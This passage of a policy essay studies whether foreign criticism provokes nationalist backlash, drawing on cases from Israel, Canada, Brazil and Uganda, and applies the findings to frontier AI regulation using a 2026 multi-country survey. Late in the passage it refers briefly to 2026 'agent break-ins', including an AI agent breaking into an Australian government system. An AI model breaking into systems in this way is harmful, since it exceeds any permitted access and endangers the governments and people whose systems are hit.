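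Finally, the effect of criticism depends a lot on who hears it. By a rough calculation from Gruffydd-Jones's results, satisfaction with the Chinese government would hardly change if only people who look for the American criticism saw it. If state television showed it to everyone, satisfaction with the central government would rise by 3 points among two-thirds of the public, or about 2 points overall. A government that wants a backlash therefore has a reason to publicise what its critics say, and critics who fear one may do better to avoid publicity. Foreign comment on a frontier AI law is usually technical and little read, so it should cause little backlash but will also win over few voters.

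### From opinion to legislation

None of these experiments studied a legislature. Tingley and Tomz cite research finding that public opinion has a significant effect on environmental policy, but they mention a more cautious estimate. They note that criticism might have done less damage if they had asked about individual politicians, because voters judge politicians on much besides climate.

Officials can also react differently from citizens. The State Department's first trafficking report, in 2001, put Israel in Tier 3, the lowest grade. According to Efrat and Yair, the grade alarmed Israeli officials, who responded with more investigations, raids on brothels and help for victims. Twenty years later, ordinary Israelis who were told of an invented Tier 3 grade became less interested in fighting trafficking. Officials worry about their country's standing and their own careers, and they know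 what the other government could do next.

Canada's experience in 2025 shows that foreign pressure can provoke a backlash among voters and still lead to a concession. In early January the governing Liberals trailed in the polls by more than 20 points. President Trump then threatened tariffs and talked of making Canada the 51st American state. The Liberals replaced their leader with Mark Carney, who promised to stand up to Trump, and won the election in April. Two months later Carney's government dropped its digital services tax at Trump's demand.

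President Lula's approval likewise rose after the July 2025 tariff announcement against Brazil. But the AI bill stalled, though deputies would have had a good reason to pass it quickly if that reaction had carried over to technology law.

### Uganda's Anti-Homosexuality Act

The best-known case of a law passed in defiance of foreign pressure is Uganda's Anti-Homosexuality Act. A British colonial law already made sex between men a crime there. In October 2009, David Bahati, a ruling-party member of parliament, introduced a bill with much harsher penalties, including death in some cases. Western governments protested, and some threatened to cut aid.

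At first the pressure seems to have worked. In January 2010 President Yoweri Museveni told his party that the bill had become a foreign policy issue and that it should take Uganda's interests abroad into account. Parliament's term ended in 2011 without a vote on the bill, and Bahati had to introduce it again the next year.

At a meeting in Quebec in October 2012, Canada's foreign minister criticised Uganda's treatment of gay people. Rebecca Kadaga, the speaker of Uganda's parliament, replied that her country was not a Canadian colony. Crowds welcomed her home at the airport, and she promised to pass the Anti-Homosexuality Bill as a Christmas present to Ugandans. Parliament passed it in December 2013, with life imprisonment in place of the death penalty. President Obama warned President Museveni that the law would complicate relations with the United States. Museveni signed it on 24 February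 2014 in front of foreign journalists, and a government spokesman said the president wanted to show Uganda's independence from Western pressure.

This fits backlash theory closely, but there were strong domestic reasons for the law. In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, 96% of Ugandans said society should not accept homosexuality. Churches campaigned for the bill. Kadaga had ambitions of her own, and Museveni faced a possible challenge from his prime minister. At the party retreat in February 2014 where Museveni said he would sign the bill, the party's members of parliament also endorsed him as their only candidate for the next election. Signing was popular with the people whose support he needed, regardless of foreign criticism.

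There was also foreign pressure in favour of the law. American evangelical activists had spoken against homosexuality at a conference in Kampala seven months before Bahati introduced his bill.

The spokesman's statement is weak evidence that criticism caused the signature, because a politician gains by claiming to defy foreigners even if he would have signed anyway. The timing is better evidence, since Kadaga made her promise straight after quarrelling with the Canadian minister, and the bill had been stuck for three years until then. Foreign criticism probably delayed the law at first and later made it more attractive for politicians to pass. But with 96% of the public hostile to homosexuality and the churches campaigning, a law like this was likely in any case.

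Uganda's Constitutional Court struck down the 2014 Anti-Homosexuality Act in August of that year because too few members of parliament had been present for the vote. By then, donors had suspended or redirected some aid. Years of foreign pressure did not change the country's politics, and in 2023 parliament passed a new Anti-Homosexuality Act, with the death penalty for some offences. President Museveni signed it, as he had the first.

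In an interview with the University of Chicago, Terman mentions reports that abuses of LGBT people rose after Western countries condemned Uganda and Nigeria in 2014. Both countries adopted new anti-gay laws that year, so the laws themselves could explain the rise.

Ugandan politicians could win votes by defending a view that nearly everyone held, but a frontier AI law would not have such broad support. Outside pressure could cause a similar reaction over AI only if a large part of the public were already attached to the policy that foreigners attacked.

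### What the public wants from AI regulation

The best recent evidence on that comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. Because the researchers combined these features at random, they could measure how much each one affected people's choices.

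People cared most about safety, choosing proposals aimed at it 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. They also preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones, but these gaps were about a quarter as large.

| Country | National or international rules? | Safety or innovation? |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain | International | Safety |
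| United States | No clear preference | Safety |
| China | National | Leaned towards safety, but too slightly to rule out chance |

The two countries that build most frontier models are thus the two where people are least attracted to international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with trade and environmental politics, where public opinion also tends to follow a country's competitive position. Respondents in both countries still tended to agree that AI requires regulation. On a scale from 1 to 7, Chinese respondents averaged 5.6, the highest of the seven countries, and Americans averaged 5.4.

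This suggests that foreign critics of American policy would do better to ask for safety and say little about international authority. Most Americans already want their government to test these models, but they are divided on whether it should accept foreign rules. The results for China are less promising, since people there prefer national rules and the state can choose which foreign criticism to broadcast.

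Pressure to loosen a law may be more likely to provoke a backlash than pressure to tighten one. Germans and Britons favoured safety more strongly than people in most of the other countries. A European minister who proposed weakening the EU's duties on frontier models just after an American threat would be giving in to foreign pressure on an issue where the public already disagreed. These are close to the conditions in which defying foreign pressure helps a politician at home. European companies that want looser rules may therefore be better off if Washington keeps quiet.

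The survey covered AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, but not frontier models, and the preference for international rules was strongest for warfare. People who like the idea of international rules may still resent criticism from a particular country. The survey also predates the agent break-ins of 2026, and Lundgren and Tallberg expect preferences to change as people experience the effects of AI.

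The survey also suggests caution in treating public opinion as a guide to legislation. People with high incomes, a university education and professional jobs cared less about safety relative to innovation than people with none of those advantages. Most legislators and most people who lobby them belong to the first group.

A survey experiment could test directly how people react to foreign criticism of AI policy. Respondents in Britain, for example, would read that their government had passed no frontier AI law, a law that only made companies publish safety frameworks, or a law that also required outside audits. They would then read either no criticism or criticism from the EU, from China, or from Australia after an AI agent had broken into an Australian government system. Twelve groups of about 390 people, or 4,700 in all, would be enough to detect a 10-point difference in approval in most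 cases. Before reading any of this, respondents would pick the headline they most wanted to read, as in the Chinese experiment, to show whether the criticism would have reached them in real life. The main outcome should be support for compulsory audits, with approval of the government measured separately. At the end, respondents could choose to send a message to their member of parliament, which would be a little closer to legislation than an answer on a scale. If Tingley and Tomz's findings carry over to AI, criticism should matter most for the government that required frameworks but no audits. If Terman is right about rivals, criticism from China should do the least good.
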